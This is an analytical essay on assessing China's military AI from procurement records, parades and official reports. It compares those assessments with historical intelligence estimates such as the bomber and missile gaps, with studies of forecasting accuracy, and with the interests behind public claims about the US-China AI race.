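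Many of the requests are specific. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Several are for software to identify submarines from sonar data, a field where the United States has an advantage the PLA wants to remove. Another describes an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of fake samples, built from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also wants software that helps commanders make decisions, partly to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers.

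These are the buyer's specifications. One request is for cameras that can identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. The PLA hoped to get such cameras, but the request isn't evidence that any company delivered them. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know which requests led to workable systems, or how well those systems perform.

Most of the budgets are small, and the deadlines are often only three to six months. The CSET researchers infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas and may not expect much from each one. They found no requests for major weapons systems, probably because the data excludes classified requests and the PLA publishes the others partly to attract companies that haven't worked with it before.

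The figure of 9,000 is easy to misuse because it covers any request that may involve AI, including requests for data collection or for hardware that could support AI. It also includes some satellite requests in which the researchers couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations. The researchers don't count requests by technique or task, because many involve several at once. Readers can't easily check the quotations, since the documents have gone offline and the researchers omit the citations because the material is sensitive, though they offer to answer questions about their sources.

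### What it has bought

A contract is better evidence than a request, because the PLA has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years, awarded to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Adams estimates that China spent at least $325 billion on defence in 2025. At that rate, those contracts would be less than 0.1% of two years' spending.

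The PLA may spend more on AI than these procurement notices show. They too leave out secret contracts, and the money for a fighter's AI may be in the fighter's budget. McFaul and colleagues say they can't claim that their notices are representative of everything the PLA buys.

The trend is also uncertain. The researchers lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, so they compare May to December in each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, although the researchers report it as 16%. The total value rose by 12.5%. These increases could mean that the PLA bought more AI or that it published more of its purchases.

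Neither CSET study matched the 2,857 contracts to the 9,000 requests, so the ratio of about one third between them does not show what share of requests succeed.

The contracts are most informative about suppliers. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The PLA can evidently get AI from China's commercial sector, which matters because that sector produces the best Chinese models.

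### How the PLA uses DeepSeek

Some of the requests in the CSET data are for DeepSeek's models. The data end in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and became famous, so later use is probably wider. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, military institutions often publish research on how they could use DeepSeek's models, and some trials are already under way. Private companies have won more of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts than state-owned ones.

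"The PLA uses DeepSeek" is true, but it can refer to very different applications. An analysis that The Cipher Brief cites found DeepSeek in the PLA's efforts to modernise military healthcare. Using a chatbot in a hospital doesn't make an army more dangerous in the way a better targeting system would. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, a contractor can also install one without the company's help, so military use alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

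The Pentagon's December 2025 report contains about as much as American officials have said publicly about China's military AI. According to DefenseScoop, it says that in 2024 China kept investing in military AI for unmanned systems, surveillance, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. The Pentagon considers language models useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. According to the previous year's edition, using them for propaganda might appeal to the PLA because its researchers had complained of too few staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content.

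The officials also wrote that cooperation with companies and universities gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems". This is a judgement about access, and the PLA could still make poor use of the opportunity.

### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese defence specialists have themselves written about the difficulties. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of these writers thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces. They worried about collecting and managing military data, making good sensors, keeping networks secure and maintaining communications in an intense war. They also thought that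 the PLA's testing was inadequate, and that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

These doubts are fairly credible because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticising the PLA, and because they were writing for other Chinese experts and so had little reason to mislead foreigners. Since open criticism is risky, Bresnick treats some recommendations as disguised criticism, so that a call for better sensors suggests the present ones are inadequate. That is often reasonable, but an American engineer can recommend better sensors without meaning that American sensors are bad.

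The articles may also be wrong, or their writers may not have been cleared to know about the best systems. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, which came out a month before the period ended. Some of the problems could have eased since then, though better language models don't improve sonar.

### Parades, exercises and captured drones

China's military parade in September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. Adams notes that the PLA displayed some weapons that were in service and others still in development.

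A parade can show that a weapon, or at least a convincing model of it, exists. Robert Peters, a specialist in strategic deterrence, said in TWZ's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China’s Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?* that it was unclear how many of the systems were mock-ups. He cited a Chinese bomber that looks like the American B-2 but, according to the US Air Force, isn't stealthy at all. TWZ itself says past experience doesn't support the idea that many of the weapons are decoys. But even if every drone was real, spectators couldn't see its software or tell whether its AI worked.

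Exercises are more useful because the equipment has to do something. Adams says that after a reorganisation in 2024, the PLA held several exercises that demonstrated its ability to coordinate command and control in joint operations. But an observer watching 80 drones fly in formation may not be able to tell whether they are autonomous, following planned routes or controlled by an operator. The organisers also know what the "enemy" will do, or at least choose who plays it. Peters points out that the PLA hasn't fought a war since 1979.

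Russia's war in Ukraine provides better evidence on its military AI than anything available on China's. Russian drones have only limited AI, but when Ukrainian forces capture one, engineers can identify its processor and camera and perhaps copy its software. That drone may have been an experiment, though, and the next batch may run different software.

Adams's remarks are consistent with the view that Russia is learning quickly but still using fairly simple AI. In 2025 Russia announced a separate military branch for unmanned systems, which should spread good methods from one unit to others. Russian hackers are adding language models to their attacks, and Adams thinks this will probably help them automate operations against American networks. He also says the war has slowed some of Russia's research on new technologies, and that Russia is using the conflict to "explore" AI for military systems.

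### What spies can add

Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation told TWZ that American intelligence can collect a lot of data on Chinese weapons once they are deployed, but has more trouble with those still in development. Warships are easy to follow because they are large and China builds them in only a few places. Missiles and high-technology systems are smaller and easier to hide. Christopher Miller, who was acting defence secretary in 2020 and 2021, was less worried and called tracking Chinese weapons "a pretty standard collection requirement".

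Secret collection could answer questions that no public document can. An intercepted message might show which units have received a system, and a stolen test report might show how often it failed. But the PLA may not know how good its AI is. If its testing is as weak as the Chinese experts think, stolen test results will contain the same errors. Officers may also lie to their superiors. In October 2025 China announced the removal of nine military leaders, and Adams thinks Xi sees corruption as a threat to the PLA's readiness. If a corrupt officer exaggerates a system's performance in a report, an agency that intercepts it could be misled.

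### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Adams can tell Congress that the PLA had about 550 intermediate-range missiles in 2025, up from 500 a year earlier. He gives no such number for AI, and it isn't clear what he would count. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and if the PLA installs one target-recognition program on 5,000 drones, that could count as one AI system, 5,000, or one for each unit that knows how to use them.

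Much of the hardware is also dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military uses. A server that manages a hospital's records could help plan an attack, and a commercial camera drone can carry a grenade. By counting servers and drones, an analyst can estimate the most the PLA could do with them, but the PLA may be doing far less.

The quality of the software is even harder to judge from outside. Suppose a program searches satellite images of 10,000 ships for American warships, of which there are 20. It recognises 95% of them and mistakes 1% of the other ships for American warships. It will find 19 warships and raise about 100 false alarms, so only 16% of its alerts will be right. If an update cuts the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, there will be about 10 false alarms, and two in three alerts will be right. The update would make the program useful as a weapon overnight, but satellite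 photographs would not show the change. The Americans could then make the program unreliable again by changing how their ships look from above.

This example also shows why results in war are much better evidence than specifications, because what matters is how accurate a system is when an enemy is trying to make it fail. Until there is a war, an estimate of military AI should have a much wider margin of error than a count of missiles, and the date of the estimate matters more.

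### Is a strong military programme a sign of approaching superintelligence?

People have some reason to see Chinese drone swarms as a sign that China is nearing superintelligence. Military AI and frontier models draw on the same chips and many of the same skills. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA is looking for advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. Armed forces that want AI can also give companies money and political protection. If China were building superintelligence for military reasons, it might do so inside the armed forces, where no public benchmark would measure the result.

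This inference is weak because the PLA would be buying much the same things if superintelligence were 50 years away. Suppose there is a 95% chance of seeing a large military AI programme if China is close to superintelligence, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing the programme would then raise the estimated probability that China is close from 5% to only about 5.3%. These figures are invented, but nearly every large army wants drones and targeting software, so the chance of seeing such a programme can't be much lower if China isn't close.

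Russia has used AI in a major war for years, yet few people expect it to reach superintelligence first. The skills that improve a battlefield drone, such as making a small program run on a cheap chip and keep working despite jamming, are mostly different from those needed to train a very large model.

The sums in the public contracts are also far too small. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per chip for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950. At that price, all $535.5 million would buy about 27,000 chips, with roughly 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. A secret programme could have a much bigger budget, but the evidence for it would have to come from other sources.

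The PLA also asks for DeepSeek's models, which it would have less reason to do if it had something much better of its own. This is only weak evidence, because a secret laboratory might not share its best model with the rest of the armed forces. But most of the public evidence suggests that the PLA gets advanced AI from companies, so the companies' models are better evidence of how close China is to superintelligence than the army's drones are.

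### Does a lead in frontier models give military advantage?

A commentary in The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. The conclusion may be right, but the reason isn't sufficient. If both countries take four years to put a new model into service, the country that is seven months ahead in models will still be seven months ahead on the battlefield. What can cancel the lead is a difference in how fast they absorb it:

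lead in the field = lead in models + rival's time to absorb − leader's time to absorb

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead in models but takes 48 months to put one into service, while China takes 36. China would then field the equivalent system five months earlier. When putting a model into service takes years, the two countries' times are quite likely to differ by a year or more, which can easily outweigh a model lead of a few months. Probasco and colleagues also say, though without the arithmetic, that America's lead in models doesn't mean its armed forces will be better at using AI.

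Nobody knows whether the American or Chinese military is absorbing AI faster. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and something troops can trust. Battlefield AI needs clean data, clear rules about who may use it, and connections to old equipment that was never designed for it. Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA may lack people with the right skills, and that its centralised decision-making could keep it from making good use of software that advises commanders. An army that distrusts its officers may buy such software and then not let them act on its advice.

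The armed forces also need access to the leading models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. It then refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A country can therefore lead in AI while its armed forces are in dispute with one of the companies responsible for that lead.

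Even if a military has full access to a frontier model, the model may be no use on the battlefield. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon covers only models that run in the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. A smaller program running on a drone would still work without the connection, and a country doesn't need the best frontier models to build one.

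However, armies may be slow to absorb AI only the first time. Once an army has connected its data and trained its people, it might be able to replace one model with a better one in weeks. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering commercial models to millions of its staff through its GenAI.mil platform. It started with Google's and announced within weeks that it would add xAI's. Early reviews were mixed, and much of the use is office work, but each new American model could now reach those users quickly.

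A lead also matters more in cyber operations, because an attacker needs no new vehicles or missiles and can use a better model almost as soon as it exists. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the best American models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Intelligence analysis is probably in between, since it needs good data and secure networks but no new weapons.

So the value of a lead depends on the job. A six-month lead in frontier models might help a team of hackers a great deal this year but hardly help a submarine crew. If AI began to speed up AI research and the lead grew to several years, it could outweigh even large differences in how fast the two countries absorb new models, and it would eventually matter to the submarine crew too.

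## How earlier estimates of a rival's technology turned out

During the Cold War, American analysts judged hidden Soviet programmes from parades, boasts and published papers, much as they now judge Chinese military AI. Many of those secret estimates are now public, and historians know roughly what the Soviet Union had, so anyone can compare the two.

### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, observers thought they saw at least 20 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber. Apparently only ten were there, flying past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. Since part of any air force is always out of service, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably all the Bisons in existence.

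In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bison bombers and 300 Bear turboprop bombers by mid-1959. They thought it had about 75 of the two types combined at the time. They admitted that they knew little about Soviet plans, so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would need. They assumed that leaders who wanted to destroy American nuclear forces would have to rely on bombers and would therefore build many of them. They added that Moscow might prefer to concentrate on missiles, which it did. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

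Two years earlier, before the display, the agencies had forecast about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. That was much closer to the truth, so the new evidence had made their forecast worse.

In the summer of 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the photographs with disproving the US Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. In 1957 US intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and they did not cut this forecast to between 100 and 200 until 1958. The president's son, a White House aide, compared the two estimates in a *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* and noted that the armed services had disagreed about the 1957 figures. The Army thought them too high, the Navy accepted only the low end, and the Air Force wanted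 them to cover bombers alone, which would have meant a larger total once tankers were added.

Analysts could use photographs to correct the count of existing bombers almost at once. But the forecast also depended on a belief about what Soviet leaders wanted, which photographs could not settle.

### The missile gap

The missile gap began with a real Soviet success. In August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellite. By 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production had started. According to the CIA's own history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact.

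The table compares the forecast that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The longer-range forecast for mid-1963 was only four to five times too high, because the Soviet build-up happened a few years later than predicted.

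The main evidence was that Soviet crews kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and a country that keeps testing a missile usually means to deploy it. But the SS-6 was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile with storable fuel. The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would mass-produce the first version that worked.

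Some analysts noticed that evidence was missing. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated from American experience that building a force of about 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen signs of such an effort. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the critical evidence, and U-2s had in fact photographed only part of the Soviet Union. But people can use that argument to dismiss any photographs that show no missiles, until few places are left to search.

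The next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy forecast 50 ICBMs on launchers for mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The true number was four, which was outside the range of the forecasts and less than a tenth of the lowest.

Satellites and a spy corrected the error. The U-2 flights had ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down, but that August an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev mainly wanted to create an impression of strength.

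In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. The same document, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), later published by the State Department's historians, forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The same agencies had been badly wrong 19 months earlier, so better evidence evidently helped more than better analysts would have.

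The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963. One of its reasons, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", though a bluffing government also behaves aggressively.

Penkovsky was also right to warn that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. A later estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection puts the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Someone who concluded in 1961 that the Soviet missile threat was a myth would soon have been making the opposite mistake, underestimating the force.

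### Soviet cybernetics

Soviet planners became enthusiastic about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in the late 1950s. The Communist Party endorsed it in its 1961 programme, and Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might control whole Soviet industries by 1970. If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this memorandum and the CIA branch that studied the supposed threat.

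The evidence for Schlesinger's forecast was mostly what Soviet scientists and officials had published about their hopes, which were sincere. But the ministries fought over who would control the planned network, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full version. By then the Soviet computer industry had decided to copy IBM's machines. Satellite images could not have corrected the forecast, because there was nothing to photograph, and it gradually proved wrong as the network failed to appear.

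Schlesinger treated a plan as if it were likely to succeed. Readers make the same mistake if they take the agencies' sentence about China's aim for 2030 as a forecast.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The closest precedent for today's claims about AI concerns Japan's "fifth generation" computer project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand ordinary speech and translate between languages. The project's researchers planned to use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions, and hardware that could work on many conclusions at once.

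Americans had good reason to take the plan seriously. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in televisions and were passing them in memory chips. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. American computer companies set up a joint research corporation in Texas under Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. The Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The agency promised a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

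The Japanese researchers achieved much of what they had planned in hardware. They built machines with hundreds of processors that drew logical conclusions very fast. But those machines did not understand speech or translate well, and few customers wanted them, partly because ordinary workstations were improving quickly. When the project ended in 1992, after spending about 54 billion yen, the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

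America responded to the 1983 warning and kept its lead, but the response doesn't seem to have been the reason. Strategic Computing also fell far short of the machine intelligence it had promised. Neither country's programme centred on neural networks, which underlie today's frontier models, so even a careful measurement of which country led in logic programming would have revealed little about which would lead in AI 40 years later.

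The Japanese project relied on an unproven method, whereas Chinese AI developers are following one that already works and are only months behind. Japanese memory-chip companies were in much the same position around 1980, and they did overtake their rivals.

### Two surprises

American analysts have also underestimated how soon a rival would succeed. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the earliest the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earlier date. A CIA report on 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although an American weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

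The analysts had relied largely on guesses about how much uranium the Soviet Union could mine and on how long the work had taken in America. They underestimated the uranium supply and didn't know how much spies had helped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. They also knew, as everyone did after Hiroshima, that a bomb was possible. A country that is behind in AI can likewise see what the leader's models do, and may be able to steal their weights. But the stolen design didn't put the Soviet Union ahead, because the United States already had a stockpile by the time of the first Soviet test.

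More recently, China's nuclear stockpile grew faster than the Pentagon had expected. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. In mid-2021 independent researchers found large fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs. That November the Pentagon raised its forecast to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. A year later it said the stockpile had passed 400, so by its own figures the number of warheads had doubled in about two years.

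Some of that growth may be a correction to a Pentagon count that was too low, since independent experts already estimated that China had about 320 warheads in 2020. The Pentagon's 2020 forecast was also not strictly wrong, because it gave a minimum ("at least"). Even so, anyone who had planned for about 400 Chinese warheads in 2030 would have had to redo their plans.

### Iraq, missed and then imagined

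Before the Gulf War of 1991, American agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon but had missed most of its programme. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than 20. The Iraqis had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that America had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had mostly watched for purchases of modern centrifuge parts. The programme came to light that summer through a defector and through the inspectors, who photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the magnets away.

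In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

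Some of the evidence came from an informant whose story of mobile germ-weapon laboratories turned out to be invented. More came from aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department correctly judged that they were better suited to conventional rockets. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College suggests that the analysts may have gone wrong by concentrating on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons. If they had assigned probabilities to centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side, the rocket explanation would have been harder to neglect.

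Analysts were readier to believe in a hidden programme in 2002 because they had missed a real one in 1991. When critics punish an agency for one kind of error, it shifts towards the other, a pattern psychologists call "accountability ping-pong". Something similar may have happened after the Soviet bomb surprised analysts in 1949, as a decade of overestimates followed. The Chinese warhead surprise might now make an agency more inclined to expect rapid Chinese progress in AI as well, which the evidence about AI may or may not support.

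### What happens when somebody keeps score

Historians choose their cases because something dramatic happened, so to find out how often intelligence analysts are right, researchers have to score every forecast in a large set, including the routine ones.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared forecasts with outcomes, using reports that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's Middle East and Africa division wrote between 2005 and 2011. In the internal version of each report, the analysts rated the likelihood of each forecast event from 0 to 10. A typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely (1 in 10) to start an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later established what had happened.

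In 94% of the 1,514 forecasts that could be scored, the analysts gave more than 50% to an event that happened or less than 50% to one that didn't. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the overall percentage of predicted events that happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were also underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Treating their 75% as 90% and their 25% as 10% would have improved the scores.

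The score Mandel and Barnes found may not hold for official statements about a rival's AI, because many of those statements would fall into one of two groups the study excluded. The first group was forecasts with words such as "could" or "might", about 16% of the total, which implied no clear probability. The second was about a fifth of the rest, which were too vague for anyone to say whether they had come true. When the researchers included the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50% guesses, the score was still good, at 0.097.

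A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored. It found no support for the idea that the analysts succeeded mainly because their topics were easy, and it found that they were again underconfident. Easy questions might still explain some of the success, since it's usually safe to predict that there will be no war in the next six months.

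Friedman's results are much worse. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four defence colleges. Each person was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. The survey produced over 63,000 answers.

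When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this. They were even more overconfident about the future than about the present.

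They also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever outcome the question named. Friedman asked half the participants how likely it was that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average. Someone asked only "How likely is it that China will lead in 2030?" will probably give too high a number, as will someone asked only about the United States. An easy precaution is to ask each person both questions and have them make the answers add up to no more than 100%.

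Some participants spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't (lower is better). That is a useful improvement for so little reading, but they would still have done better by answering 50% to every question.

The two studies are compatible. The Canadian analysts wrote about the region they covered and took their time, and their managers reviewed and challenged their judgements. Friedman's officials answered quickly on many subjects, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition, not of finished intelligence. The questions also differed, because analysts largely choose what to forecast, while a survey writer can pick questions with surprising answers. So the gap between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of how much review helps.

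Research on American analysts is more mixed. Friedman describes two studies. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation and found that the agencies were very overconfident at first and then improved. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The reports containing those forecasts mostly lacked numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the analysts meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a reply to Stastny and Lehner, objects that the readers' numbers closely followed their own forecasts. Some of the errors may therefore have been the readers'.

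The right correction for a claim about AI depends on who is speaking. If an official says in an interview that he is 90% sure China will win, Friedman would advise treating this as closer to 60%. Applying the same discount to a carefully reviewed, short-term estimate could make it less accurate. Mandel and Barnes also warn other agencies against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasting records. None of these studies covers the kind of claim at issue here. The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, and few people have scored official forecasts of a rival's research over five or ten years.

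### A base rate, and how far to trust it

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Four of the alarms above were about a rival taking the lead in a technology: bombers, missiles in service, cybernetics and Fifth Generation computers. None came true in the form people feared, but four cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. A common rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 6, or about 17%.

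The answer changes a lot with the choice of cases. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips, and adding that case gives 2 in 7, or 29%. The Soviet Union was first to test an ICBM and to launch a satellite, and counting those two firsts as one more case gives 3 in 8, or 38%. A starting estimate of about one in four that the rival takes the lead roughly when predicted seems defensible, but anything from 10% to 40% would be hard to refute.

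Famous cases are a biased sample, and it isn't clear which way the bias runs. False alarms make good stories, so histories probably give them too much space. Correct warnings get less attention, and few people remember that the agencies predicted the Soviet missile force of 1963 almost exactly. Failures to warn become famous when they end in an explosion, but a failure to notice a rival slowly taking over a market may never be counted as an intelligence failure.

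In these cases, analysts who forecast hidden forces a few years ahead with poor evidence were wrong by a factor of four or five more than once, and by far more in the early missile forecasts. The errors shrank within months once satellites could photograph the bombers and missiles. Research is harder to check, because satellites can show how many data centres China builds but not whether someone inside has found a better algorithm. Forecasts of Chinese computing power should therefore improve as evidence accumulates, but forecasts of who will make a particular discovery may remain poor until the discovery is public.

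The best precedent also depends on the claim. The Soviet bomb and Japanese memory chips are good precedents for the claim that China will match today's American models, because in both cases the follower knew that the goal was possible and roughly how to reach it. That is a reason to put the probability well above the base rate. The Fifth Generation is a better guide to the claim that China will build superintelligence first, since nobody has built it or knows which method would work. American companies face the same uncertainty, so it is a reason to doubt anyone's confident date, not evidence that the United States would get there first.

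## Interests and pressures behind claims and assessments

During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles. But even the Navy, which competed for that money, forecast more than ten times as many as there turned out to be. Knowing what a source wants therefore suggests which way it might err, but not what the right answer is.

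### Allowing for an interest

As with statements about China's aims, a claim by a speaker with something to gain can be tested by asking whether the speaker would say the same thing if the opposite were true. For example, a reader might think there is a 40% chance that a new Chinese chip is nearly as good as Nvidia's, and then hear Nvidia, which wants permission to sell in China, say that it is. If there is a 90% chance that Nvidia would say so when it's true and an 80% chance when it's false, the statement raises the reader's estimate only to 43%.

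The same words from an official who defends the export controls would be much stronger evidence, because officials seldom volunteer that a rival is getting around their policy. If, for illustration, the official had a 20% chance of saying this when the chip is good and a 2% chance when it isn't, the estimate would rise to 87%.

Nvidia's statement is weak evidence for the claim, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the chip must be bad. The calculation covers only the speaker's word. If Nvidia published test results, a reader could check them.

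Moonshot made a statement against its own interest when it launched Kimi K3 and conceded that two American models were noticeably better to use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did something similar in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His remark supports the case for the chip controls that Beijing wants Washington to lift. But Liang may also have wanted help getting chips, so it isn't always obvious whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest.

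### Who gains from which claim

AI companies can use the Chinese threat to ask for lighter rules and tax breaks. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes. In the same submission the company asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. That October it asked the government to extend a tax credit to AI data centres, and pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51.

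OpenAI stood to gain from both requests, but China's lead in electricity is real. The claim that this lead will make the United States lose the AI race is weaker, because China lacks the chips to use all that power for AI.

A company may also describe its lead differently to different audiences. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies' companies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". The two statements don't contradict each other, but investors pay for a lead that nobody can overcome, while officials are more likely to act if the lead is in danger.

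More recently, Amodei and other executives have called for slower development, which seems to go against their own interests. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Sacks was right that a company's actions are better evidence than its appeals. But a company that slowed down alone might lose customers to competitors, so carrying on doesn't prove that its executives aren't worried.

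Chip makers gain if Washington believes that export controls have failed. In the spring of 2025, when Nvidia was losing Chinese sales, its head Jensen Huang said that China was "right behind us" in AI and called the controls a failure. His first remark fairly describes AI models, but not chip production. Huang also has unusual access because he advises the president on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

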